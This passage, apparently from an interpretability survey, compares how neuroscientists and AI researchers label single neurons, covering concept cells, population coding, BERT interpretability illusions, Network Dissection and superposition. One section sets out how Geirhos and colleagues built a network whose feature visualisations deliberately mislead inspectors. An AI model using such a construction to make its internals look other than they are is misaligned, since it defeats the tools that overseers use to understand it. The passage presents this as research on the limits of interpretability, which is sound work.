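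The 85 per cent figure is rough, because it counts every unsampled cell as unexplained, though some may behave like the familiar ones, and because it equates understanding a cell with predicting its variance. A later survey by the Allen Institute in Seattle recorded some 60,000 cells in the visual cortex of mice. According to Lab Manager's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds*, fewer than 10 per cent responded as the textbook model predicts. About two thirds of the rest responded reliably to something, but in more specialised ways. The remaining third did not respond reliably to any stimulus in the experiment, though they might respond to others.

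### Hands and simplified objects

In the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of the visual pathway, many cells respond to complicated shapes, and it is much less clear which stimuli an experimenter should try. In 1972, Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender described a macaque cell that had responded to none of their stimuli until someone waved a hand in front of the screen, when it fired vigorously. They spent the next twelve hours testing it with paper cutouts. No simple physical measurement explained which cutouts drove the cell best, but their ranking matched how much each one looked, to the experimenters, like the shadow of a monkey's hand. The ranking is good evidence about those cutouts, but it does not show that "hand" is what the cell responds to, because the experimenters could not try every shape that resembles a hand in some respects but not in others.

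In the early 1990s Keiji Tanaka and his colleagues made the search systematic. They showed a monkey many objects, picked the one that excited the cell most, and made a picture of it. They then simplified the picture step by step, for instance by removing a colour, a texture or a part, and kept each change only if the response stayed as strong. They treated the simplest picture that still produced the full response as the cell's critical feature. In one often-reproduced example, they reduced a tiger's head seen from above to two black rectangles on a white square.

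This procedure can show that much of an object is unnecessary for a cell's response, but the result depends on the starting object. For the five-strip cell, a search that starts from the narrow bar stops there, with a response of 3, because there is nothing to remove except the bar itself. A search that starts from the grating stops at the grating, with a response of 9, because removing any stripe weakens the response. The procedure therefore gives one cell two "critical features". An experimenter who only removes parts also can't discover that adding something would make the cell fire more.

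### Labelling network units by their strongest examples

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes how researchers extended the search for a preferred stimulus to trained networks. They commonly run a large dataset through the network, sort the inputs by how strongly they activate a unit, and look for something the top examples share, or they synthesise a new input that activates the unit as strongly as possible.

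Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much a unit's label can depend on the dataset. They fed 624,712 sentences to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and took one vector of 768 numbers from the last layer for each sentence. The sentences came from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. The Quora questions that most strongly activated coordinate 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date, and in the novels they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

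To see how common this was, pairs of annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences were chosen. Some sets contained the strongest examples for one of 25 coordinates or one of 33 random directions, and 29 sets contained random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for coordinates, 82 per cent of those for random directions, and 14 per cent of those with random sentences. Across the four sources, each coordinate had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

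The result for random directions means that a clear pattern among the top ten was not evidence that a coordinate had a meaning of its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues call the coordinates neurons, but the coordinates come from the last layer's output vector, not from inside an MLP block, so there was little reason to expect them to do better than other directions.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace most of the illusion to how sentences are arranged inside BERT. The four sources occupy separate regions of the vector space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different neighbourhood for each source. Sentences in the same neighbourhood tend to be alike, so the top ten will often share a topic even if the direction does not track that topic anywhere else. For most pairs of sources, the activation ranges of the two top tens did not overlap, so an activation that is extreme in one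 source could be unremarkable in another. Some of the patterns may also have come from the annotators, since one found 1.6 patterns per set and another found 0.56.

Some patterns persisted when the dataset changed. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each source's sentences into five groups, from weakest to strongest activation, and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. By chance, this would happen for 1.7 per cent of coordinate-word pairs in one source, and for almost none in all four sources at once. It happened in all four for 1.9 per cent of pairs. Some directions therefore have effects that hold across very different texts, but lists of top examples are a poor way to find them.

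As a precaution, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, which combines many text collections, and each set of top prompts comes from at least two of them. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text, such as ordinary prose. Circuits, which consist of many units, can also change with the prompts that researchers use to find them.

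### Images made to excite a unit

By synthesising an image, a researcher can try inputs that a dataset does not contain. The usual method starts with random noise, then repeatedly calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation and adjusts the pixels to increase it. Additional rules keep the image from becoming noise that a person cannot interpret. For a unit in the last layer of an image classifier, the result may look like a collage of feathers or dogs.

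Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that these images can be unrelated to what a unit does with photographs. They first built a network that deceives the method on purpose. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to donuts, and let E be a small added classifier whose output is 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. With a very large constant k, they combined these as follows:

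B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in any photograph, but the image synthesized for it shows a donut. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the whole last layer of Inception-V1, an older image classifier, with circuits like this one, its accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

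Ordinary networks contain no such trap, so the researchers also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known class, such as cats. If the synthetic image for the cat unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues scaled similarity so that photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a synthetic cat had little more in common with photographs of cats than photographs of airplanes did. Similarity rose in the last third. The test covered only one method and the last-layer units of one network.

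Geirhos and colleagues also proved that an investigator can infer very little about the rest of a unit's behaviour from its highest and lowest points. For almost any function, another function has the same maximum and minimum at the same inputs but very different values in between. This holds even if the investigator knows that the function is a neural network. The proof limits what anyone can guarantee from the images, but does not show that they mislead in every real case. Geirhos and colleagues still consider the images useful for exploring a network, though not for confirming a claim about it.

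### Predicting responses to new inputs

Neuroscientists have improved on fixed lists of stimuli by using a cell's own responses to design new ones. In 2019 Ponce and colleagues used the firing of cells in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex to guide an algorithm that made new images from the most effective ones. In the same year Walker and colleagues trained a network to predict the responses of cells in the visual cortex of mice, used it to synthesise the image predicted to excite each cell most, and showed the images to the same cells. Many of these images looked quite unlike the bars and gratings of earlier work. Showing an image to the cell confirms that it is effective. But the search can stop at an image that is merely better than similar ones, it can find only images that the generator can make, and it leaves the cell's weaker responses unexplored.

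Weaker responses matter because they make up most of a unit's activity. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used an automatic measure of image similarity to guess which of two images would excite a unit more, based on the nine images that excited it most. The guesses became less accurate as the pairs' activations became less extreme. Sampling examples from the whole range of activation would expose this, but a sample from a single dataset would still have the blind spots that Bolukbasi and colleagues found.

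The most direct test of a label is whether it predicts the unit's responses to inputs that weren't used to choose it. This test matters more now that language models write the labels, often for thousands of units at a time. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) had a language model write ten new texts to fit each label, then compared the unit's activation on them with its activation on 1,000 random texts. Their score is the proportion of pairs, each with one new text and one random text, in which the new text activates the unit more, so a useless label scores about 0.5.

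Their own method, PRISM, collects 1,000 texts from the top 1 per cent of a unit's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model describe each group. The separate descriptions can account for polysemantic neurons, which a single label cannot describe properly. They tested PRISM on neurons and sparse autoencoder latents against earlier methods that give one description per unit.

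| Units described | Earlier method, one description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope latents | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Most of these scores are close to chance. The best-of-five scores for neurons look better, but some of that gain comes from choosing the best description after seeing the scores, which a method with only one description can't do. Kopf and colleagues write that PRISM's best description scores highest for every model, but their own figures for Gemma Scope contradict this. They also found that descriptions fitted the top quarter of activations about as well as they did in the main test, but fitted weaker activations less well.

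A description could score high on this test and still omit other inputs that activate the unit, because a language model writes the new texts from the description. The test can show that texts about songs activate a unit described as responding to songs. But if the unit responds just as strongly to dates of battles, and few of the 1,000 random texts mention such dates, the score will hardly change.

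## Recording single cells and recording populations

In a brain, unlike in a network, the recording instrument limits what can count as one unit. Some instruments sum the activity of millions of cells, while others pick out the spikes of a single cell.

### What each instrument measures

Since the 1860s, physiologists have recorded the electroretinogram, a change in voltage at the surface of the eye when light strikes the retina. It sums currents from millions of cells, and currents of opposite sign cancel. A small response can therefore mean either that the cells responded weakly or that large currents cancelled out. Recordings from a whole nerve were similarly ambiguous, because a stronger signal could come from more fibres firing or from the same fibres firing faster.

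In the mid-1920s, Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman, working in Cambridge, distinguished between these two possibilities. They took a small frog muscle with only a few sensory endings and cut away strips until just one ending still worked. Then they hung weights on the muscle and recorded the amplified signal from its nerve. The impulses in the single fibre were all about the same size. A heavier weight made them more frequent, and if the weight stayed on, the frequency gradually fell. This is why later physiologists counted spikes per second.

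Experimenters record from single cells deep in a living brain by inserting a microelectrode, a fine wire or glass tube with a tip a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, because they can't dissect out single fibres at that depth. Hubel described a tungsten version in 1957, shortly before he and Wiesel recorded from the cat's cortex. Today's main instruments differ greatly in what one reading covers.

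| Instrument | What one reading measures |
|---|---|
| Electroretinogram | Summed voltage from the whole retina |
| Functional MRI | Change in blood oxygen in one voxel, a block of tissue a few millimetres across |
| Local field potential | Slow voltage changes near an electrode tip, mostly from synaptic currents in many cells |
| Calcium imaging | Light from a fluorescent indicator in an outlined patch, often one cell body, too slow to show every spike |
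| Microelectrode outside the cells | Spikes from one or several nearby cells |
| Microelectrode inside a cell | Voltage of that cell |

Nikos Logothetis estimated in 2008 that a typical voxel holds about 5.5 million cells. If half of them fired only to vertical stripes and half only to horizontal ones, the voxel would respond equally to both and appear to have no preference, though every cell in it had one. The balance is rarely perfect, and in 2005 Kamitani and Tong used slight biases across many voxels in the visual cortex to work out which orientation a person was looking at.

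A multi-electrode array combines many microelectrodes. The Utah array, from the early 1990s, has about 100 needles, and Neuropixels, a more recent probe, records from 384 sites at once. An array provides more units of the same kind. Because it records them together, it also shows whether they tend to fire at about the same time, which an experimenter can't learn by recording each cell on a different day.

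### How spikes become units

An electrode outside the cells picks up every spike that is large and close enough, so the experimenter has to work out which spikes came from the same cell, a process called spike sorting. A program filters out the slow changes in voltage, marks each moment when the signal crosses a threshold, and cuts out the waveform around it. It then summarises each waveform in a few numbers and groups similar ones into "units". Since a cell can't fire again for a millisecond or so after a spike, a unit with many shorter intervals between spikes must contain spikes from more than one cell. Experimenters call such a unit a "multi-unit", and one that seems to come from one cell a "single unit".

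A single unit is therefore an inference, and it can be wrong. If the electrode shifts slightly, one cell's spikes change shape, and the program may sort them into two groups. If two cells produce similar spikes, the program may group them together. If one of those cells fires to faces and the other to houses, the resulting unit responds to both and looks polysemantic, although neither cell is.

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded 343 single units and 650 multi-units in people with epilepsy. Of these 993 units, 51 responded consistently to different pictures of a particular person, building, animal or object. Eight of the 51 responded to two such things: 2 of the 30 single units and 6 of the 21 multi-units. The numbers are small, but one would expect a higher proportion among multi-units if some of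 them mixed cells with different preferences.

Sorting also works badly for quiet cells, because a program needs enough spikes from a cell to recognise them as a group. This partly explains why, by Olshausen's estimate, experimenters miss so many cells in V1. One unit that Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston and otherwise fired about once every 35 seconds. At that rate it would produce about 50 spikes in a half-hour session. The experimenters showed seven photographs of her six times each, and the unit fired nearly 5 spikes per showing on average, which added about 200 more. Without those photographs, they might not have noticed the unit.

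### Two neuron doctrines

The neuron doctrine is the anatomical claim, made in the late nineteenth century, that nerve cells are separate from one another. Camillo Golgi had invented a stain that colours only a few cells in a piece of tissue, but colours those few almost completely. He thought that the cells joined into one continuous net. Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the same stain and concluded that they were separate. Electron microscope images resolved the question in the 1950s by showing gaps at the synapses. Channels connect some nerve cells directly to their neighbours, but most are physically distinct.

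In 1972 Barlow asked in the title of a paper whether there was a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology. His was a claim about meaning, that the activity of a single cell can stand for something the animal perceives. Cells could be separate without this being true. He summarised his position in five "dogmas", which he called speculative and which The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces. In paraphrase, they are:

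1. To understand the nervous system, it is enough to describe what each cell receives from other cells and what it sends them.
2. Sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as they can with as few active cells as possible.
3. The pattern that makes a cell fire, its trigger feature, comes to match patterns that recur in the environment, through both development and experience.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level cells, each of which stands for something about as complex as what a word stands for.
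5. The faster such a cell fires, the more certain it is that its trigger feature is present.

The reason for the first dogma is that nothing else in the brain monitors the cells' activity. David Marr, a leading theorist of vision, accepted this but objected that a description of cells leaves out what they compute and why. A description of the transistors in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor leaves out the same information.

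The second and third dogmas concern representing stimuli with few active cells. If three neighbouring points of light usually appear together as a short line, one cell for the line can replace three active cells for the points. Experiments of the time gave some support to the idea that experience shapes which patterns cells respond to. Blakemore and Cooper reported in 1970 that kittens raised among stripes of one orientation had few cortical cells that preferred the perpendicular orientation.

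The fourth dogma is the controversial one, and it doesn't follow from the others. In a passage that *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* quotes, Barlow wrote that perceptions arise from a few cells in "a very large population of predominantly silent cells". Economy is a reason to keep few cells active, but those cells could still mean something only in combination, like the letters of a word. The fifth dogma also has a problem. Many visual cells fire faster when the contrast rises, so a high rate may reflect a strong stimulus rather than a good match.

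### Grandmother cells and concept cells

Barlow suggested that a large college of "cardinal" cells represents what a person perceives at a given moment, with only a few of the cells active at once. In an older idea, the pontifical cell, a single cell represents everything the person perceives at that moment. *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* calls this older idea implausible on many grounds. Barlow's critics usually attacked a different idea, the grandmother cell, which fires for one familiar person and for nothing else.

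The name "grandmother cell" began as a joke, as Barwich (2019) recounts in *The Value of Failure in Science*. In a 1969 lecture, Lettvin told students about a fictional neurosurgeon who removed the brain cells that stored a patient's memory of his mother. The patient still understood what a mother was but no longer remembered his own, and the surgeon went on to study grandmother cells. At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed "gnostic units" for complex things such as faces.

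One objection to grandmother cells is that they waste capacity. If each of 100 cells stands for one thing, and only one is active at a time, the group can represent 100 things. If exactly five are active at a time, the group has about 75 million possible patterns. A person with only one cell for her grandmother would also stop recognising her grandmother if that cell died, and she would need a spare cell for each new person she met. A defender can reply that several cells may represent the same thing, which would protect against cell death but use even more cells. Hubel and Wiesel doubted that grandmother cells existed, but admitted that they had no good alternative.

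The concept was also hard to test because nobody had defined it precisely. Barwich asks whether such a cell would respond to *my* grandmother or to *a* grandmother, and whether it would respond to her voice or the smell of her house as well as her face. She treats the idea as a failure that neuroscientists mostly forgot without disproving it. Roy (2020) disputes this in a commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*. In *An extension of the localist representation theory*, Roy (2013) argued that grandmother cells are common in the brain. That paper lists Barlow and Jeffrey Bowers as defenders of the idea and Quian Quiroga among its opponents, even though Quian Quiroga's recordings are the evidence that people most often cite for it.

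Those recordings came from eight patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The electrodes reached the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of people, animals, objects and buildings. In a later session the experimenters showed three to eight different versions of each picture that had produced a response. They counted a response if the unit fired at least two spikes and its firing exceeded the baseline average by more than five standard deviations.

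Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average these responded to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures. The Aniston unit responded to all seven photographs of Aniston by herself, but not to photographs of her with Brad Pitt. Another unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and the written words "Halle Berry". These stimuli have no shape or colour in common. Eight of the 132 units responded to pictures of a person or object and to its written name, but to no other names.

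Quian Quiroga and colleagues concluded that these units carry an abstract, sparse signal of identity, in which few cells respond to any one thing and each cell responds to few things. They said they were not claiming that one cell codes for one person, because some units responded to more than one person or object and the experimenters could test only a tiny fraction of possible stimuli. They added that finding an effective picture so quickly suggests that each cell responds to several things. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her *Friends* co-star.

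The argument from luck rules out one cell per concept, but it doesn't rule out thousands of duplicate cells that each respond to Aniston alone. Suppose a patient's medial temporal lobe contained only a million cells, and each of the 94 things in the first session had exactly one cell that stood for it. With about 47 units per session, the experimenters would find one of those cells in roughly one session out of 225. They found 51 consistent units in 21 sessions.

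The concept cells therefore support part of Barlow's fourth dogma, since their signals are about as abstract as a word. They less clearly support its claim about perception, because they start to fire about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, and people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures. The cells may help to store memories of what other parts of the brain have already recognised.

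### A direction spread over four cells

In some parts of the brain, cells respond so broadly that it would be strange to say that any one stands for a particular thing. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner studied cells in the motor cortex of monkeys that reached for targets in different directions. Each cell fired fastest for one direction of movement, and more slowly the further a movement was from that direction. A single cell's firing rate was therefore a poor guide to the direction of movement, yet the monkeys reached accurately.

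The experimenters gave each cell an arrow in its preferred direction, scaled it by how much the cell's firing rate had changed, and added the arrows. The sum, called the population vector, pointed close to the direction of the actual movement.

Four invented cells are enough to show the calculation. They prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and for a movement in direction θ each fires at a rate of

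20 + 10 cos(θ − preferred direction)

spikes per second. For a movement at 60 degrees:

| Preferred direction | Rate | Change from 20 | Arrow (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 25.00 | 5.00 | (5.00, 0) |
| 90° | 28.66 | 8.66 | (0, 8.66) |
| 180° | 15.00 | −5.00 | (5.00, 0) |
| 270° | 11.34 | −8.66 | (0, 8.66) |
| Sum | | | (10.00, 17.32) |

A negative change reverses a cell's arrow, so the third cell, which prefers 180 degrees, contributes an arrow towards 0. The sum points to 60 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 17.32/10. No single cell's rate is enough to determine this direction. The second cell's rate of 28.66, for example, fits a movement at either 60 or 120 degrees.

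Real cells' firing rates also vary from trial to trial. If each rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 spikes per second, the four-cell estimate is typically off by about 16 degrees. With 400 cells spread evenly around the circle, the error falls to about 1.6 degrees if the cells' errors are independent. Errors that many cells share do not average out in this way, and recording cells one at a time can't reveal them.

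The population vector is one way to combine the rates, and it relies on the preferred directions being evenly spread. Without the third cell, the same sum gives 74 degrees, although the other three rates still determine the direction exactly. The method also relies on descriptions of single cells, because each arrow depends on its cell's preferred direction. Georgopoulos's result is therefore evidence against treating one cell as a complete signal, but it doesn't make descriptions of single cells useless.

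### Cells that mix several variables

In the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, many cells do not have even a broad preference for one variable. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 cells that other experimenters had recorded there in two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw two objects in sequence, from a set of four, and had to remember the objects and their order. In one version of the task, it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In the other version, it picked out the two objects in order by looking at them. With 12 possible sequences and two versions of the task, there were 24 conditions.

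Many cells responded to particular combinations, such as one object in one of the tasks, a property that Rigotti and colleagues called mixed selectivity. To test how much these combinations contributed, they altered the recorded responses so that no cell distinguished between the two tasks on average. A classifier using the whole population could still identify the task better than chance, and it improved as they added cells. They found the same for the other task variables.

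Mixing can increase what a simple readout is able to separate. Suppose a monkey gets a reward if exactly one of two things is true: the colour is blue (a = 1) or the shape is square (b = 1). A linear readout multiplies each cell's rate by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. If one cell signals a and another signals b, no weights will work. Either property alone must push the total above the threshold, but both together must leave it below, and neither must leave it below as well. A third cell that fires in proportion to a + b doesn't help, since the readout could already compute that sum. A cell that fires only when both are true does help:

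a + b − 2ab

This total is 1 when exactly one property is present and 0 otherwise. There are 16 ways to divide the four combinations of colour and shape into rewarded and unrewarded. A linear readout can produce 14 of them from the first two cells, and all 16 once it has the third. The mixing has to be nonlinear to add the last two. The linear mix h₁ = a + b in the two-coordinate layer only changed the axes. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that physiologists have found little purely linear mixing in recordings.

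Rigotti and colleagues measured this flexibility by the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent directions spanned by the responses to the 24 conditions. Dimensionality was high when the monkeys answered correctly and fell when they made mistakes, although a classifier could still tell from the activity which objects they had seen. This links the mixing to behaviour only as a correlation, since the cells may have mixed less because the monkeys had lost track of the task.

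High dimensionality can be a disadvantage, since a readout that can separate every combination may learn each one separately and miss what they have in common. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes two macaques that learned almost exactly the colour-and-shape rule above. The experimenters recorded 376 prefrontal cells from the first training session onwards, and dimensionality fell as the animals learned. How much a population mixes variables therefore seems to depend on the task and the stage of learning.

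### The case for networks and the replies

In 2015 Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, argued that the network should replace the single cell as the basic unit of function in neuroscience. He thought the focus on single cells came largely from the instruments available, since the Golgi stain and the microelectrode both show cells one at a time. He also pointed to activity that receptive fields do not explain, such as the rhythms that continue in the visual cortex when the eyes are closed.

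Yuste argued from anatomy that each cell in the cortex receives a very large number of inputs, and that the more widely cells are connected, the less any one of them matters. He compared studying cells singly to watching a film one pixel at a time. The comparison helps his case less than it may seem to, because a complete record of the pixels does contain the film. The viewer lacks a description of how the pixels go together.

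Yuste's clearest experimental example was a study of mice that ran through a virtual maze and turned left or right. Individual cells in the parietal cortex were active for only part of a run, and their activity varied from trial to trial. The activity of the whole population followed one path through its possible states before left turns and another before right turns, so the experimenters could predict the choice. Yuste acknowledged that the evidence for network models was still correlational, and that models with many free parameters can produce the same result in many different ways. Experiments he cites also provide direct evidence against the claim that single cells hardly matter, since electrically stimulating one cortical cell was enough to change a rodent's behaviour.

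Mikail Rubinov replied that Yuste had not clearly separated models of real brain circuits from artificial neural networks, which have become mainly tools for analysing data. He doubted that the classic artificial models had explained much about the brain, and suggested looking for patterns in large recordings first and building theories afterwards. Yuste largely agreed, and wrote that he was not yet convinced anyone had validated a biologically inspired network model. He suggested that a successful model should predict behaviour, perception or the circuit's future activity with quantitative accuracy.

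Others have since made the claim more generally. Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham argued for a "neural population doctrine" in 2019, and Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden set out its main concepts for the study of cognition in 2021. They treat the activity of n cells at one moment as a point in an n-dimensional space, and ask how the point moves and which directions matter.

Recording a population can explain why a monkey's arm stays still while many cells in its motor cortex fire in preparation for a movement. Suppose a muscle receives the difference between two cells' rates, r₁ − r₂. If both rates rise from 10 to 30 during preparation, the difference stays at zero. If they then change to 35 and 25, the muscle receives a signal of 10. Matthew Kaufman and colleagues reported in 2014 that preparatory activity in monkeys lay largely in directions that cancel in this way. An experimenter who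 looked only at the first cell would see strong firing without movement and could not explain it.

However, Junya Hirokawa and colleagues found in 2019 that cells in the rat's orbitofrontal cortex fell into groups, each related to a particular part of the animal's decision. If every cell mixed variables in its own arbitrary proportions, the recordings should have shown a continuous range of cells with no distinct types. A purely population-level account could easily miss such groups, because populations with quite different single-cell preferences can have exactly the same distances between their activity patterns, as Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Xue-Xin Wei pointed out in 2021. These differences in preference may matter physically, because a cell can't fire at a negative rate and each spike uses energy. Cells therefore have a kind of privileged basis, as artificial neurons do after a ReLU.

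### Decoding information and using it

The example of the muscle that receives r₁ − r₂ also illustrates a problem with decoding. An experimenter who records both cells can calculate r₁ + r₂ and learn that the monkey is preparing to move, but that information never reaches the muscle. A classifier's success shows that the recorded activity contains some information, but not that any other part of the brain extracts it, or extracts it in the same way. A powerful enough classifier could in principle identify a face from retinal activity, because everything the animal sees passes through the retina, but few people would conclude that the retina recognises faces.

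Parker and Newsome (1998) argue that anatomy and physiology provide clues to a region's role in perception, but that the only direct approach is to examine what the region contributes to performance on a perceptual task. Newsome and his colleagues had done this with MT, a visual area where cells respond to motion in particular directions. Monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots and reported which of two directions most of the dots were moving in. In 1989 the experimenters found that many single cells in MT distinguished the two directions about as well as the monkey did. Since the monkey has thousands of such cells, it must either not use all their information or be limited by errors the cells share. Much better evidence that the brain uses these signals came in 1990, when the same laboratory stimulated small groups of MT cells with a weak current and the monkeys more often reported the direction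 those cells respond to most strongly.

The same test can produce a different result for cells that look just as relevant. Activity in another area, LIP, closely follows a monkey's decision about the dots as it forms, and an experimenter can often predict the choice from it. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues used a drug to temporarily silence each area. Silencing MT severely impaired the monkeys' judgements, while silencing LIP had no measurable effect. But in 2022 Danique Jeurissen and colleagues found that silencing LIP did bias decisions at first, and that the effect faded within a session as the animals compensated. The 2016 result might mean that the brain doesn't need the information in LIP, or that it can quickly learn to do without it.

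## Artificial neurons, directions and superposition

The first researchers to look inside trained image networks usually used the single neuron as their unit of description. In older computer-vision programs, engineers had chosen the properties to measure, such as a histogram of colours, so every number had a known meaning. Researchers treated a network's neurons the same way, naming each one after what the pictures that activated it most strongly had in common.

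### Random directions and rotated layers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, pointed out that this practice assumes a layer's own coordinates are better axes than any others. To test this, they ranked pictures by φ(x) · v, where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector for picture x and v is a random direction. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top pictures for one neuron shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, gave similar results with photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons.

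They based this on looking at rows of top pictures, without a score, and acknowledged that such pictures do not show how a direction responds to other inputs. Bolukbasi and colleagues later found that people can see a pattern in the top examples for most random directions in BERT.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a stricter test. An image network computes each neuron at many positions in a picture, so each neuron produces a map of where it is active. Bau and colleagues kept the most active 0.5 per cent of each neuron's map positions across a large set of pictures. They then compared the active areas with areas that people had labelled with about 1,200 concepts, such as lamps, legs and stripes:

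score = area covered by both / area covered by either

Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector if its best score was above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If lamps take up 1 per cent of the total picture area, a neuron counts as a lamp detector when only about 12 per cent of its active area falls on lamps, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance. They report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

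They then applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotated layer contains the same information, because the next layer can undo the rotation and produce the same outputs. If most directions were equally meaningful, the number of concepts with a detector should have stayed about the same. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also found a large drop in two other versions of AlexNet, one trained on places and one on objects.

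Rotation can matter in such a layer because the layer has a privileged basis. AlexNet's ReLUs make features more likely to align with neurons during training. BERT's output vector has no privileged basis, which may be why Bolukbasi and colleagues found its coordinates no more interpretable than random directions.

However, the privileged basis does not explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between single neurons and random directions in AlexNet, which has ReLUs. Their test was probably too easy. A direction passes if the few pictures that activate it most strongly share a theme, while Network Dissection counts it as a detector only if it is active in the right parts of many pictures.

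### Neurons with one meaning and neurons with several

Some neurons still fit their descriptions when examined much more closely. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a family of neurons in Inception-V1 that each respond to curves at a different angle. Images synthesised to activate these neurons contain curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. The neurons also respond to drawn curves at the expected angle, but only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners. When the experimenters rotated a picture, one neuron's activation fell as the next one's rose.

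Olah and colleagues also worked out from the weights how the network detects curves. Each curve-detecting neuron adds up the outputs of earlier neurons that detect short pieces of curve along the right path. When the researchers set all the weights by hand to follow this method, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. The researchers couldn't rule out that some other, rare input also activates the original neurons, but few claims about a single cell in the brain have this much support.

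The same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Its synthesised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a quality that cats and cars share. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already described another such polysemantic neuron, whose synthesised image combined a yellow dog and a bathtub. Polysemantic neurons make it hard to trace a computation because, if two neurons with five meanings each are connected, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations.

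Olah and colleagues also found a case of mixing between two layers. One layer has a neuron that detects cars, using wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no neuron for cars alone and instead represents "car" as a direction across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, a later layer can use the pattern across these neurons to distinguish them.

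### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions. In its additive form, a layer's activation vector is

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where zᵢ is the value of feature i for the current input and aᵢ is a fixed direction. Early evidence came from networks that turn each word into a vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". According to Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, one popular set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30 per cent on a larger one.

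Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that directions represent all the features a network uses, from a weak version, that they represent some. The strong version appears to be false, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because showing that a direction does not represent one feature does not rule out that directions represent others. A testable claim therefore has to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

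The accuracy of a linear readout can depend on which feature it is trained to detect. In a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear readouts trained to tell from the activations whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy reached 99 per cent when the readouts were trained to tell whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network predicts both players' moves, so the player about to move is black on one move and white on the next, and a linear readout for "black" would have to reverse its weights every move.

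The hypothesis combines three claims that researchers often treat as one.

| Claim | What it says about the activation vector h |
|---|---|
| Addition | h is the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value |
| Linear reading | For each feature there is a fixed vector bᵢ such that bᵢ · h is close to zᵢ |
| Linear change | Adding a multiple of a fixed vector to h changes one feature and leaves the others alone |

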